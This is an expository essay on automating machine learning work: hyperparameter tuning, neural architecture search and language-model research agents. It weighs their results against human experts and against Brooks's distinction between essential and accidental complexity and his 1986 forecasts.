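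$$\sigma\,[\gamma\,\Phi(\gamma) + \phi(\gamma)], \qquad \gamma = \frac{f-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\phi$ is the bell curve and $\Phi(\gamma)$ is the share of its area to the left of $\gamma$. Suppose the best error so far is 10 percent. One candidate, close to earlier trials, has a predicted error of 9.8 percent with an uncertainty of 0.1 points. Another, in a region nobody has tried, has a predicted error of 10.5 percent with an uncertainty of 2 points. The expected improvement is about 0.20 points for the first and 0.57 for the second, so the program tries the second, even though it will probably turn out worse than the current best. An experienced tuner makes the same trade between refining a good result and exploring, but without the arithmetic.

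The method has its own settings, such as how smoothly it expects the error to change as the hyperparameters change. Snoek and colleagues found that this choice made a significant difference on a task with protein sequences, and argued that the usual default assumed too much smoothness. But whoever writes the tuning software can make the choice once for many users, much as reverse-mode differentiation had to be invented only once.

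### Results against the experts

Bergstra and colleagues tested two such programs on the two data sets that had been hardest for random search. In one, the network had to classify white shapes as convex or not, and in the other it had to recognize handwritten digits that were rotated and laid over photographs. One program used a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model for predicting an unknown function. The other, the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), divides past trials into a better and a worse group and proposes settings that are common in the better group and rare in the worse one. Each automatic method had up to 200 trials, and the experts were Larochelle's team.

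| Method | Trials | Error on shapes | Error on digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPE | up to 200 | 14.13% | 44.55% |
| Gaussian process | up to 200 | 16.70% | 47.08% |
| Experts | 82 and 27 | 18.63% | 47.39% |
| Random search | up to 200 | 18.97% | 50.52% |

TPE clearly beat the experts on both, while the Gaussian process only tied with them on the digits. But the programs needed up to about 80 trials to match the experts, who had used 82 on the shapes and only 27 on the digits. The experts still got more out of each trial on the digits, but the programs could run far more trials. The programs could also try options that the experts had ruled out to keep the job manageable, such as separate training settings for each layer. Each search took about 24 hours on five graphics processors.

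Snoek and colleagues made a similar comparison on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Alex Krizhevsky had carefully tuned a three-layer network to an error of 18 percent, which matched the best published result at the time. Bayesian optimization of nine settings of the same network reduced the error to 14.98 percent. The values it found differed from Krizhevsky's and included a learning rate about a hundred times smaller. The comparison covers only one network and one expert, but his result was a strong baseline.

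After that, people mostly compared programs with each other. In a public contest in 2020, entrants submitted optimizers that tuned standard machine learning models on real data. *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* (Turner, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) reports that the programs ran without human help and that the final ranking used problems the entrants had not seen. The title states its conclusion. *A systematic study comparing hyperparameter optimization engines on tabular data* (2023) suggests how large the advantage is. It tested eleven optimizers, including the contest winner, and the best were two to three times faster than random search.

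However, people had already decided where the programs in the contest would search. *Solving Black-Box Optimization Challenge via Learning Search Space Partition* (2020), which describes one of the entries, explains that each program received a list of the settings, with their types, scales and ranges.

### Why people went on tuning by hand

By 2019 good tuning programs had been free for years, but many researchers did not use them. In *Survey of machine learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020*, Bouthillier and Varoquaux (2020) asked researchers with papers at the two conferences how they ran their experiments. The vast majority of papers with experiments had tuned their hyperparameters, but almost half of these had done it by hand, and most of the rest had used grid search. Researchers typically tuned three to five settings with fewer than 50 training runs. The exact shares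 are uncertain because the response rates were only 35.6 percent at NeurIPS and 48.6 percent at ICLR. However, *Practitioner Motives to Use Different Hyperparameter Optimization Methods* (2022) also found that manual tuning was the most common method among practitioners, followed by Bayesian optimization.

*Improved Deep Learning Workflows Through Hyperparameter Optimization with Oríon* describes how staff at Mila, an institute in Quebec, asked researchers there why they avoided hyperparameter optimization tools. The researchers thought the tools were too complicated, believed they could do better by hand, or lacked the computing power.

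The belief that people do better was reasonable at small budgets. Fifty random trials have a 92 percent chance of landing at least once in the best 5 percent of the space, but 20 trials have only a 64 percent chance. A person who has tuned a similar network knows roughly where to start, while an ordinary search program does not. Bergstra and Bengio also noted that tuning by hand gives researchers some insight into how the settings affect the result. Someone trying to understand a new method may want that insight more than a final half-percent improvement.

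Hand tuning was hard for other people to repeat. A paper could list the chosen values, but rarely the reasons for choosing them. Bergstra and colleagues went further and argued that the question of how well a type of network does on a task has no definite answer until someone says how the network was tuned.

### When one run costs millions

All these methods need many training runs, which are unaffordable when each run is very expensive. If training a model once costs $5 million, 60 random trials cost $300 million, and a search that needs a third as many trials still costs $100 million.

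The obvious solution is to tune a small model and copy its settings to the large one, but this can fail if the learning rate is copied unchanged. Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results. Adam, a common training method, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. If a unit has 100 inputs of size 1 and the learning rate is 0.001, a step that changes every weight in the same direction changes the sum by 0.1. In a wider network where the unit has 10,000 such inputs, the same step changes the sum by 10, which may be enough to make training fail. Dividing the learning rate by 100 brings the change back to 0.1.

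*Tensor Programs V* (2022), by Greg Yang and colleagues, works out rules of this kind for a whole network, including how large its starting weights should be. With these rules, the settings that suit a narrow network should also suit a wide one, so engineers can tune the small model and train the large one with the same settings. If the small model in the example costs a thousandth as much to train, 60 trials cost $300,000, or 6 percent of the cost of the large run.

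The theory replaces the search on the large model, which took too much compute to be practical. People still have to search on the small model and decide how small it can be before it stops behaving like the large one. A rule about width also can't settle every hyperparameter. For instance, the settings that keep a network from memorizing its training examples also depend on the amount of data. Still, people used to rely on experience and trials to adjust the learning rate for a wider network, and they can now calculate the adjustment from a formula, much as they calculate a gradient.

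### Language models as tuners

Unlike the older programs, large language models have learned from a great deal of what people have written about training networks. Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* gives an AI agent the code that trains a small language model and lets it edit the code repeatedly to improve the result. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues used *autoresearch* to compare agents with older methods in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026).

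Each method had 24 hours on one graphics processor, split into five-minute trials, and ran three times. The score was the average number of bits the trained model needed to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. Some methods could only choose values for 14 settings within fixed ranges, while others could change anything in the training code.

| Method | What it could change | Bits per byte |
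|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's starting settings | nothing | about 0.991 |
| Agent (Qwen3.5-27B) | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent (Qwen3.5-27B) | the code | 0.9814 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| Agent (Claude Opus 4.6) | the code | 0.9770 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Centaur (CMA-ES with Claude Opus 4.6) | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

CMA-ES keeps a running estimate of which settings work well and how they vary together, and draws its next trial from that estimate. The agent that could only choose values did worse than random search because it stayed close to where it started. Two other language model methods had access to every earlier trial, yet about half of their trials ran out of memory, roughly the same share as for random search. TPE and CMA-ES learned to avoid most of these failures.

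Ferreira and colleagues conclude that language models work best as a complement to the older optimizers. Their hybrid, Centaur, supports this. In 30 percent of trials, Centaur shows the language model what CMA-ES has learned and lets the model propose something else, which it nearly always does. They also say that the code-editing agent with Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of TPE, but with three runs each, the two are effectively tied. Their averages differ by 0.0002, while each method's scores varied by about ten times as much between runs.

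*Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026) also found a slight average advantage for CMA-ES over a language model on settings that vary continuously. It attributes the advantage to unconventional combinations that the language model would not have proposed. Both results date from March 2026, and stronger language models have come out since. In Ferreira's experiment the code-editing agent improved with a stronger model, so the order in the table may already be out of date. That experiment tuned a network with only about 50 million parameters, so it doesn't show how well an agent would do when each trial takes weeks and there is time for only three.

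### Ranges, budget and measure

In most of these experiments, people chose the ranges to search, the budget and the measure of success. These three choices differ in how much of the old tuning skill they involve.

Choosing the ranges to search takes the same skill as tuning by hand. Ferreira's team set the number of layers at 4 to 24 and one of the learning rates at 0.005 to 0.2, which required knowing what had worked before. Their software found the 14 settings automatically by collecting the constants that Karpathy had written in capital letters, so he had in effect already marked what was worth changing. An expert now supplies this knowledge once per search instead of before every trial, and even that is becoming unnecessary. In 2011 TPE could already move outside the ranges it started with, and an agent that edits code doesn't need ranges at all. Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well without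 them as TPE did with them.

People who tuned by hand also had a budget, but they could decide it as they went along, which is how Larochelle's team ran 13 trials on one data set and 102 on another. With a program, someone usually has to fix the number and length of trials beforehand, and both affect which settings score best. Five-minute trials favour networks that learn quickly, which may not be the best ones after a month of training. A program can estimate how much another day of searching would improve the result, but whether the improvement is worth the money depends on what the person paying wants.

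The measure is also older than the programs, since people tuning by hand compared networks by their errors too. But someone looking at the outputs would probably have noticed that the clinic's network with the 4 percent error never flagged a scan, while a search that minimizes the error rate would choose it. With a program, somebody has to work out beforehand what the error rate leaves out. Ferreira's team even had to choose a score for trials that crashed, and settled on 100, about a hundred times worse than any real result.

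Automatic search also requires someone to set aside examples that the search never uses and test the winning network on them, a task that people who ran a dozen trials hardly had to worry about. The more networks a program tries, the more the winner's measured error tends to understate its true error. Suppose 100 networks all have a true error of 10 percent, and someone tests each on the same 1,000 scans. If their mistakes are independent, luck alone will usually give the best of them a measured error between 7 and 8 percent. With only 10 networks, the best would typically show about 8.5 percent.

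By this test, a choice is accidental if the client has already supplied the information that settles it. The learning rate was always accidental, because once someone has fixed the data, the measure and the budget, some learning rate is best, however hard it is to find. The choice of measure and budget is essential, because no number of trials can reveal what the clinic wants or how much it will pay. Larochelle's team made both kinds of choice at once, and an observer in 2007 could easily have thought the work took a single skill.

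## Designing network architectures

Some choices in a network's architecture are ordinary hyperparameters. For example, a tuning program can set the number of layers once someone has decided what a layer does. Architecture design also includes deciding what a layer does and which results feed into which. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) wrote that designing architectures still took a lot of expert knowledge and time. They built a program to do it, and researchers still disagree about how much of the job such programs do.

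### Space, method and score

The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) divides automatic design into three parts. The search space is the set of networks the program can try. The search method picks which to try next. Scoring estimates how good each network is, most simply by training it and measuring its error on examples kept out of training.

Zoph and Le searched for networks to classify the photographs in CIFAR-10. Their networks consisted mainly of convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights called filters across an image. Each filter responds to a local pattern, such as an edge. For each layer, the program chose the filters' height and width (1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels each) and their number (24, 36, 48 or 64). That makes 64 combinations per layer, or about $10^{27}$ networks with 15 layers. The program also chose which earlier layers each layer took its input from.

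Their search method used a second, smaller neural network, the controller, which wrote out each design as a list of choices. Calculus can't improve such a list directly, because a filter cannot be 3.01 pixels wide. The controller therefore learned by trial and error. After each batch of $m$ trained networks, it moved its own parameters in the direction

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla \log P(a_t)\,(R_k-b),$$

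where $P(a_t)$ is the probability it had given to the $t$-th choice in a design, $R_k$ is the score of the $k$-th network, and $b$ is a running average of earlier scores. If $b$ is 0.80 and a network scores 0.85, all the choices in that network become more likely. A bad choice in a good network gets credit too, so the method needs many networks to sort the good choices from the bad.

The controller tried 12,800 networks, with 800 training at once on 800 graphics processors (GPUs). *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a later survey with the same main title, says the search took two weeks and started the modern revival of the field.

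The program roughly matched the best human designers, with some human help. Its best design had an error of 4.47 percent, compared with 3.74 percent for DenseNet, a leading hand-made network. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which cut the error to 3.65 percent. A newer version of DenseNet had already reached 3.46 percent, though it used a technique for saving parameters that they had left out. They had also decided where to put two layers that shrink the image, and they tuned the best design's learning rate afterwards.

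### Evolution and cheaper searches

In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) replaced the controller with a simple form of evolution. Their program kept a population of 100 trained networks. At each step it drew 25 at random, copied the most accurate, changed one connection or operation in the copy, trained the result and added it to the population. It then removed the oldest network, however accurate it was, which kept the search from settling too early on a few designs.

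One evolutionary search trained 20,000 networks on 450 GPUs in about seven days. It produced AmoebaNet-A, the first evolved image classifier to beat hand-made designs. But the program designed only the inside of repeated blocks called cells. People decided that the network would be a stack of these cells, how many to stack, and how wide to make them.

Few laboratories had the computing power for this, so researchers looked for ways to score candidates with less computation. Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, let all candidates use one common set of weights, so that a new candidate didn't have to train from scratch. They reported that this cut computation by a factor of 1,000. The scores are less reliable, however. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out that sharing prevents any single network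 from reaching its best performance.

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, found a way to use gradients in the search. Each layer performs every candidate operation and takes a weighted sum of the results, and training adjusts the weights. Suppose a layer starts with equal weights on a 3-pixel filter, a 5-pixel filter and pooling (which summarizes neighbouring values), and training changes them to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The program then keeps the 3-pixel filter and drops the others. Automatic differentiation, which already spared designers from deriving gradients by hand, could therefore also help choose the architecture.

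### Random networks from the same list

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, asked how much of this success came from the search method. Earlier papers had compared their methods with random search, but often using very few random networks. Pham's team had trained one, and the DARTS team had trained 8 on one task and 24 on the other.

Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much computing time as DARTS and used the same search space. One version trained many random networks briefly, kept the best quarter, trained those four times longer, and repeated this. It tried more than 300 networks on a text task. The other version used shared weights. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, along with those of two published networks.

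| How the network was designed | Average error | Parameters (millions) | Search cost (GPU-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand (Shake-Shake) | 2.56% | 26.2 | none |
| Evolution (AmoebaNet-B) | 2.55% | 2.8 | 3,150 |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78% | 3.3 | 10 |
| Random search, shared weights | 2.85% | 4.3 | 9.7 |
| Random search, brief training first | 3.03% | 2.2 | 9 |

The text task was scored by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the network is choosing among, so lower is better. Random search with shared weights scored 55.5 and DARTS 55.7, but a second run of the same random search scored 56.5, so the two methods were about equal. A hand-made network beat both with 54.4.

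Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 papers on new search methods from leading conferences and found that none gave enough information to reproduce its results exactly.

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, set an even lower bar: a search had to beat only the average random network, not the best of several hundred. They tested eight search methods on five image datasets. For each pair, they compared the average performance of eight networks found by the method with that of eight drawn at random from the same space, all trained with the same procedure. The search method did worse in 13 of the 40 comparisons. The largest gain was 2.87 percent, the largest loss was 3.44 percent, and only one method came out ahead on all five datasets.

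They then trained 214 random networks from the DARTS space on CIFAR-10. The worst classified 96.18 percent of the images correctly and the best 97.56 percent. Building the networks from deliberately clumsy operations lowered the average by only 0.18 points. The training procedure mattered much more. All the usual refinements together, such as longer training and altered copies of the images, raised accuracy by over 3 points, whereas the best search method had gained 0.69 points over random choice on the same images.

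Yang and colleagues concluded that most of the recent gains had come from people improving the training, not from the search algorithms. Researchers had designed the search spaces so well that almost any architecture in them would perform well.

Other experiments found that random search did worse than methods that learn. Zoph and Le compared their controller with random search on the text task, and the controller did better. Real and colleagues ran evolution, a controller and random search five times each, and both evolution and the controller beat random search. Li and Talwalkar objected that this random search had trained each of its networks in full, when brief training would have let it try far more. But their objection concerns computing time, and when each method tried 20,000 networks, the methods that learned from earlier trials still found better designs.

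### What the list leaves out

Suppose a network has four layers, and a program can choose one of three filter sizes and one of four widths for each layer. That gives 12 options per layer and $12^4 = 20{,}736$ possible networks. If training and testing each network takes ten minutes on one GPU, 800 GPUs can try them all and find the best one in under four and a half hours. None of these networks contains attention, an operation that calculates, for each word in a sentence, how much to draw on every other word.

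Adding attention as a thirteenth option expands the list to $13^4 = 28{,}561$ networks, of which 7,825 use attention at least once. A random draw has a 27 percent chance of picking one of these, so once attention is an option, finding a network that uses it doesn't require a clever search method.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, a translation network that relied on attention alone. The best earlier translation networks used attention to connect their two halves, but the halves themselves were made of convolutions or recurrent layers, which read a sentence one word at a time. Translating from English to German, the Transformer scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones, more than 2 points above the best earlier results.

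A few months earlier, Zoph and Le's program had been choosing among convolutions and recurrent layers. Its controller used a form of attention to decide which layers to connect, but the networks it designed could not contain attention. Their best recurrent layer improved Google's translation system by half a BLEU point on the same language pair.

### What search added to the Transformer

Once people had invented the Transformer, programs could improve it. In 2019, an evolutionary search that started from copies of the Transformer produced the Evolved Transformer. *AutoTrans* (2020) reports that the Evolved Transformer scored 28.4, compared with 27.3 for a Transformer of the basic size, but that the search took about 1,000 times as much GPU time as the method *AutoTrans* presents.

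*Primer* (So et al., 2021) answered the critics more directly. It agreed that earlier search spaces were often so biased that random search did well in them. Its own search space had only basic operations, such as addition, logarithms and matrix multiplication. Attention was not one of them, but a program could build it by combining them.

A list like that contains a vast number of useless programs. Seventy-eight percent of random programs as long as the Transformer's broke down within five minutes of training. Because searches that began with random programs made no progress, So's team began with copies of the Transformer, which brought back the human design they had mostly removed from the list.

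The search tried about 25,000 programs, at an average of 1.1 hours each, and two of its changes mattered. Many networks replace negative numbers with zero between layers, and the search also squared the positive ones. It also added small convolutions inside the attention step, which mix information from neighbouring words. With 500 million parameters, the resulting network, Primer, needed about a quarter of the computation to reach the same quality as a comparable Transformer. Other changes, such as multiplying some values by −1.12, did nothing, and people had to test the changes separately to find which were worth keeping.

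Primer is the best evidence that search can add something valuable that people had missed. The search found that squaring is useful in Transformers, which David So and colleagues believed nobody had shown before. But it added little compared with what it had started with.

### Programs that write the design

Language models can write the code for a network directly, so nobody has to give them a list of operations. The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains, it keeps a population of programs, a language model rewrites some of the better ones, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. This is evolutionary search with a language model in place of random changes. AlphaEvolve is weak evidence about architectures, though, because the targets that *Towards Scientific Intelligence*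 (2025) lists for it include data centre scheduling, circuit design and faster matrix multiplication, but no network designs.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to architectures in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*. They first called their paper "AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery", after the program that beat a champion at Go, and *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) cites it under that title. Their system, ASI-Arch, looked for better versions of DeltaNet, a hand-made network with linear attention. Doubling the length of a text quadruples the work in ordinary attention but only doubles it in linear attention.

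ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments on networks with 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of its designs beat DeltaNet. The team tested about 150 of these at 340 million parameters and counted 105 as better than any existing design of the same kind. They then trained five at 1.3 billion parameters. Over 14 accuracy tests, the best of the five averaged 0.97 points more than DeltaNet, while Mamba2, the strongest human-made design in the comparison, averaged 0.34 points more.

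Most of that gain came from the eight tests that the system had used during its search.

| Gain over DeltaNet, in points | Eight tests used in the search | Six new tests |
|---|---|---|
| Best ASI-Arch design | 1.52 | 0.25 |
| Average of the five designs | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Mamba2 | 0.71 | −0.13 |

The five designs also trained more slowly than DeltaNet. All the networks trained on the same amount of text, but in the time the new ones took, DeltaNet could have trained on 21 to 48 percent more. Primer's search had avoided this problem by giving every candidate the same amount of computation, so a slower design had to do well despite training on less text.

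Xu and colleagues compared ASI-Arch with OpenEvolve, a general-purpose system like AlphaEvolve. With the same language model and 120 attempts each, ASI-Arch produced a usable network in 37 percent of its attempts and OpenEvolve in 8 percent. After Li and Talwalkar's work, the obvious comparison is with random changes to DeltaNet, but Xu and colleagues don't report one among their main results. If three quarters of the designs could beat DeltaNet at small scale, it may not have been hard to beat there. The team produced all these figures itself, including those from two reruns of the search.

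The system also relied on human ideas. The team gave it a summary of about 100 papers on linear attention. A language model that classified the sources of the system's design ideas traced 51.7 percent to those papers and labeled 10.1 percent original. In the 105 best designs, only 6.6 percent of the ideas were labeled original. A human designer might score about the same, since most good designs build on earlier ones. When GPT-5.5 prepared the summary instead of people, the search did about as well over its first 120 results.

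Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent*, criticize this whole approach, saying that language models struggle to write complex designs that work and tend to repeat patterns from their training data. Their alternative collects working parts from existing code and lets an ordinary algorithm choose the general direction of each change, while the language model fills in the details. They are promoting a rival method, but ASI-Arch's failure rate fits their first criticism.

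Other systems automate parts of the search that people used to set up. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model writes a first design and the search space around it, and a conventional algorithm then searches that space. The model does the job of the person who added attention to the list. In *Bilevel Autoresearch* (2026), a language model writes code for the search method itself.

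*AutoResearch-RL* (2026) reports that its agent, which edits the code for training a small language model, beat human experts on a single-GPU test. The paper also claims to prove that the agent converges to the best result in the "reachable configuration space". Such a proof would not apply to designs that the agent's edits can't reach.

People still supply most of the scoring. In *A Multi-Agent LLM System for Automated Tuning of Specialized Neural Network Models* (2026), a researcher fixes the task, the measure, the baseline and the part of the program that can be changed before the agents write anything. ASI-Arch is a partial exception, since a third of each design's score came from a language model that rated designs on qualities such as elegance and novelty. But people had set the scale for those ratings, on which DeltaNet got 5 points and a later hand-made version of it got 10. In the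 final tests, the later version averaged 0.58 points less than DeltaNet.

### Search in the leading models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their full designs, so nobody outside the companies can say how much of the leading models of 2026 came from automatic search. The public record suggests it was a small part, at least until recently. Xu and colleagues write that the Transformer has dominated work on text and other sequences since it appeared, and the alternatives they describe, including Mamba, were also designed by hand.

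Automated search has contributed some components. In 2017 a program at Google picked out Swish, a smooth replacement for the rule that turns negative numbers into zero, though other researchers had already proposed the same function under another name. Meta used Swish in its Llama models from 2023.

Programs may still be able to produce a new basic design. Most of the searches described here chose from lists that excluded one, and systems without such lists are only about a year old. The published tests of these newer systems also involve networks far smaller than the leading models.

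### Whether people have mechanized the job

Architecture design is accidental by the same test that made the learning rate accidental, since some network is best whether or not anybody has thought of it. Someone who believes the line between essential and accidental complexity is fixed, and who accepts this test, has to call inventing the Transformer accidental work. If they instead use Brooks's 1986 list, which includes algorithms, inventing the Transformer was essential work, but so was finding the two useful changes in Primer, which a program did.

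The tool-relative view has a different difficulty, because applying it requires knowing what the tools of the day can do. In 2019 researchers disagreed about that, even when they were looking at the same programs. Someone who credited the search methods with the good networks would have said that tools could now design a cell, so the task had become accidental. A reader of Yang and colleagues would have credited the people who wrote the lists and still called the task essential.

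The problem-relative view explains the dispute best, because the two sides had different problems in mind. A program can find the best of 20,736 given networks without anyone's judgment, and people automated jobs of that kind in 2016. Finding a network that translates well is a problem with no fixed list of candidates, and a person had to realize that a translation network could work without recurrent layers. But the view doesn't explain why the second problem was so much harder to automate, since by its strict test the architecture is accidental in both.

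Brooks's conditions for automatically generating sorting routines explain the difference better. Filter sizes and widths are a short list of parameters, people already knew many networks built from them, and thousands of trials can replace explicit rules for choosing among them. In 2016 nobody had a short list of parameters that could describe a translation model built from attention alone.

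## Whether the distinction has predicted anything

That explanation is easy to give now that everyone knows which searches worked. The labels in all three cases have the same weakness, because anyone who calls the learning rate accidental today already knows that programs can set it. A test of whether the distinction predicts anything would have to label tasks "essential" or "accidental" before the tools exist, then check which tasks the tools can do.

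### What a fair test needs

To test whether the distinction predicts anything, researchers would first list the tasks that people in some trade spend their time on, using timesheets rather than a history of inventions. They would write down what each task has to achieve, so that nobody could restate the problem later. People who knew the work, but not how its tools would develop, would label each task essential or accidental. On a date fixed in advance, other people who hadn't seen the labels would judge which tasks tools had mechanized.

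Suppose that by then tools have taken over 40 tasks, 30 labeled "accidental" and 10 labeled "essential". Whether this 3-to-1 ratio supports the labels depends on how many tasks of each kind people still do. Here are three possible full counts.

| Labels | Tasks labeled accidental | Share mechanized | Tasks labeled essential | Share mechanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 60 | 50% | 40 | 25% |
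| Worthless | 60 | 50% | 20 | 50% |
| Misleading | 120 | 25% | 20 | 50% |

Someone who looks only at the mechanized tasks sees the same 30 and 10 every time and can't tell these outcomes apart.

People cite gradients, hyperparameters and architectures because machines took them over, at least in part, so they are a sample of that kind. Whether or not the labels are useful, a critic will find some tasks that experts wrongly called essential (there are 10 in the top row), and a defender will find plenty of supporting examples, such as registers, loop counters and memory management.

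Brooks chose his evidence the same way, by picking the three advances that had helped programmers most. He didn't look for failed attempts to remove accidental difficulties, and he labeled difficulties essential or accidental after the tools had worked.

### Chores that stayed

Data cleaning, which few people would call the essence of a job, is the best-known chore that has outlasted attempts to get rid of it. Steve Lohr (2014), in the *New York Times* article *For Big-Data Scientists, 'Janitor Work' Is Key Hurdle to Insights*, reported estimates that data scientists spent 50 to 80 percent of their time collecting and preparing data. In a 2020 survey by Anaconda, which distributes data science software, respondents estimated that they still spent nearly half their time loading and cleaning data. These are people's own estimates, and AI agents that write cleaning code may have changed the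 share of time since.

Configuration has lasted too. Sculley and colleagues at Google (2015) warned in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that a mature system can have far more lines of configuration than of ordinary code.

A defender could answer that some of this work was never accidental. If a payroll file has a blank where an employee's hours should be, the employee may have worked no hours, forgotten to report them or been on leave. No program can tell which from the file alone, so this part is essential by the criterion of whether the client has supplied the necessary information. Converting dates to a single format is accidental by the same criterion. But a fair test would require data cleaning to be split this way on the list from the start, not after it had proved hard to automate.

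### Brooks's forecasts of 1986

Brooks's paper is the closest thing to a fair test of the distinction so far. In it, he gave a forecast and a reason for each of the nine tools he doubted, and for the remedies he recommended. Two of those remedies are at the end of the table.

| Candidate | Brooks's forecast and reason | What happened | Who disputes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | A substantial difference, mostly by getting programmers trained in modern design. The first high-level languages had already brought the biggest gain. | No tenfold gain. Ada survives mainly in defence, aviation and similar fields. | Luu: later languages brought large gains |
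| Object-oriented programming | Hopeful, but it removes only difficulties in expressing a design. | Slow to spread by 1995, standard later. No measured tenfold gain. | Cox: interchangeable components are a silver bullet |
| Artificial intelligence | No revolution. Recognizing speech or images doesn't help anyone decide what a program should do. | Right for the decade, wrong about what came later. | Luu: neural networks now do both, and might help programmers too |
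| Expert systems | Good advice for inexperienced programmers, if experts can explain what they know. | Rule-based advisers never became central to programming. | Nobody prominent |
| Automatic programming | Works for a few tidy problems, with no visible way to extend it. | Right for the decade. Language models now write ordinary programs from plain requests. | Bennett applies it to language models and still expects no tenfold gain |
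| Graphical programming | Nothing convincing will emerge. Software has no natural picture, and screens are too small. | Common in teaching and some engineering, rare elsewhere. | Harel: visual languages improve engineers' thinking |
| Program verification | Important for secure systems, but it saves no labour and can't show that the specification is right. | Largely right. | Luu: Brooks overlooked tools that find errors without a full proof |
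| Environments and tools | Marginal returns, because people had already solved the problems with big payoffs. | Version control, automated tests and frequent builds became standard. | Luu: frequent builds alone can double output |
| Workstations | Welcome but not magical, because thinking already fills most of the day. | Machines became far more than ten times faster. | Yourdon: a fivefold gain from workstations and tools; Luu |
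| Buying instead of building | The most profound long-run trend in the field. | Right. | Luu accepts the gain but not the contrast with languages |
| Prototyping | Promising, because clients can't specify a system before trying versions of it. | Building in repeated versions became normal. Nobody has a good figure for the gain. | Nobody prominent |

Brooks predicted that none of nine technologies would bring a tenfold gain within ten years, and he seems to have been right about all of them. But tenfold gains from a single tool are so rare that someone who had never heard of essence and accident could have made the same predictions, so his reasons are more informative than his record.

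Brooks gave two reasons for doubting graphical programming, one accidental and one essential. The accidental reason was that screens in 1986 had too few pixels to show a serious diagram. The essential reason, which he considered more fundamental, was that a program has no single natural picture. Screens have improved enormously since then, but most programmers still write text, as someone who trusted the distinction would have expected. This is the most convincing success in the table.

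Brooks's forecast about verification also holds up in detail. He thought proofs would matter for the kernels of secure operating systems but would take a great deal of work. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported such a proof in *seL4*, for a kernel of about 8,700 lines. The proof took roughly 20 person-years.

Brooks's predictions about programming environments were less accurate. In 1995, according to Luu, Brooks heard that Microsoft rebuilt its software every night and wondered whether that was too much work. Google and other companies soon wrote systems that let programmers merge and rebuild all day. Luu estimates from experience, not measurement, that this change alone should easily double productivity on a large project compared with weekly builds. However, Brooks had named databases that keep track of details for a whole team as perhaps the biggest gain left in this area, which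 fairly describes modern version control.

Brooks argued that using $n$ copies of a program in effect multiplies its developers' productivity by $n$. By that measure, any package sold to more than ten customers brings more than a tenfold gain, so the mass market was the silver bullet he said nobody could see. He evidently didn't count it as one, perhaps because the programmers themselves worked no faster.

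In Brooks's account of why people began to buy software packages, requirements that had looked essential for twenty years turned out to be preferences that people would give up at the right price. In the 1950s and 1960s, studies kept finding that companies wouldn't use standard payroll packages because their requirements were too specialized. By the 1980s such packages were in wide use. Neither the packages nor the companies' needs had changed much, but computers had become far cheaper. The buyer of a $2 million computer could afford another $250,000 for a customized payroll program, but nobody would pay that to go with a $50,000 office computer, so companies adapted their payroll procedures to the package instead.

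### The narrow claim and the broad one

The narrow claim, that no single development would bring a tenfold gain within a decade, held up. In 1995 Brooks reviewed the cures promoted in 1986 and 1987 and found that none had produced the dramatic effect its inventor promised. He had also made a more hopeful forecast, that all the innovations together would bring a tenfold gain. The consultant Tom DeMarco told him he had seen no organisation achieve this, and Brooks conceded that the forecast looked too optimistic.

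The broad claim that software "will always be hard" has no date or measure, so no event could clearly refute it. Brooks came closest to making it testable when he wrote that nobody could ever expect software productivity to double every two years, as hardware's did. Five doublings in a decade would be a 32-fold gain, and no one has reported anything like that.

Only the broad claim, that tenfold gains will stay rare whatever people invent, depends on the distinction. A forecaster could defend the narrow claim by pointing out that such gains are rare, but defending the broad one takes a reason like the one Brooks gave. The narrow claim's success over ten years is therefore only weak evidence for the broad one.

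### The test now running

AI systems that write code are the most serious candidate for a silver bullet since 1986. GitHub launched the first widely used AI coding assistant in June 2022. If such tools count as one development, Brooks's ten-year period for them ends in 2032.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output within twelve months by using AI. Output meant merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a batch of changes that a programmer proposes to add to the shared code, and merging it means accepting it. The company did not limit the use of its AI tools. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

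The company reached that level in the tenth month. Active developers each opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Merged requests per engineer, the official measure, rose by a factor of 2.31.

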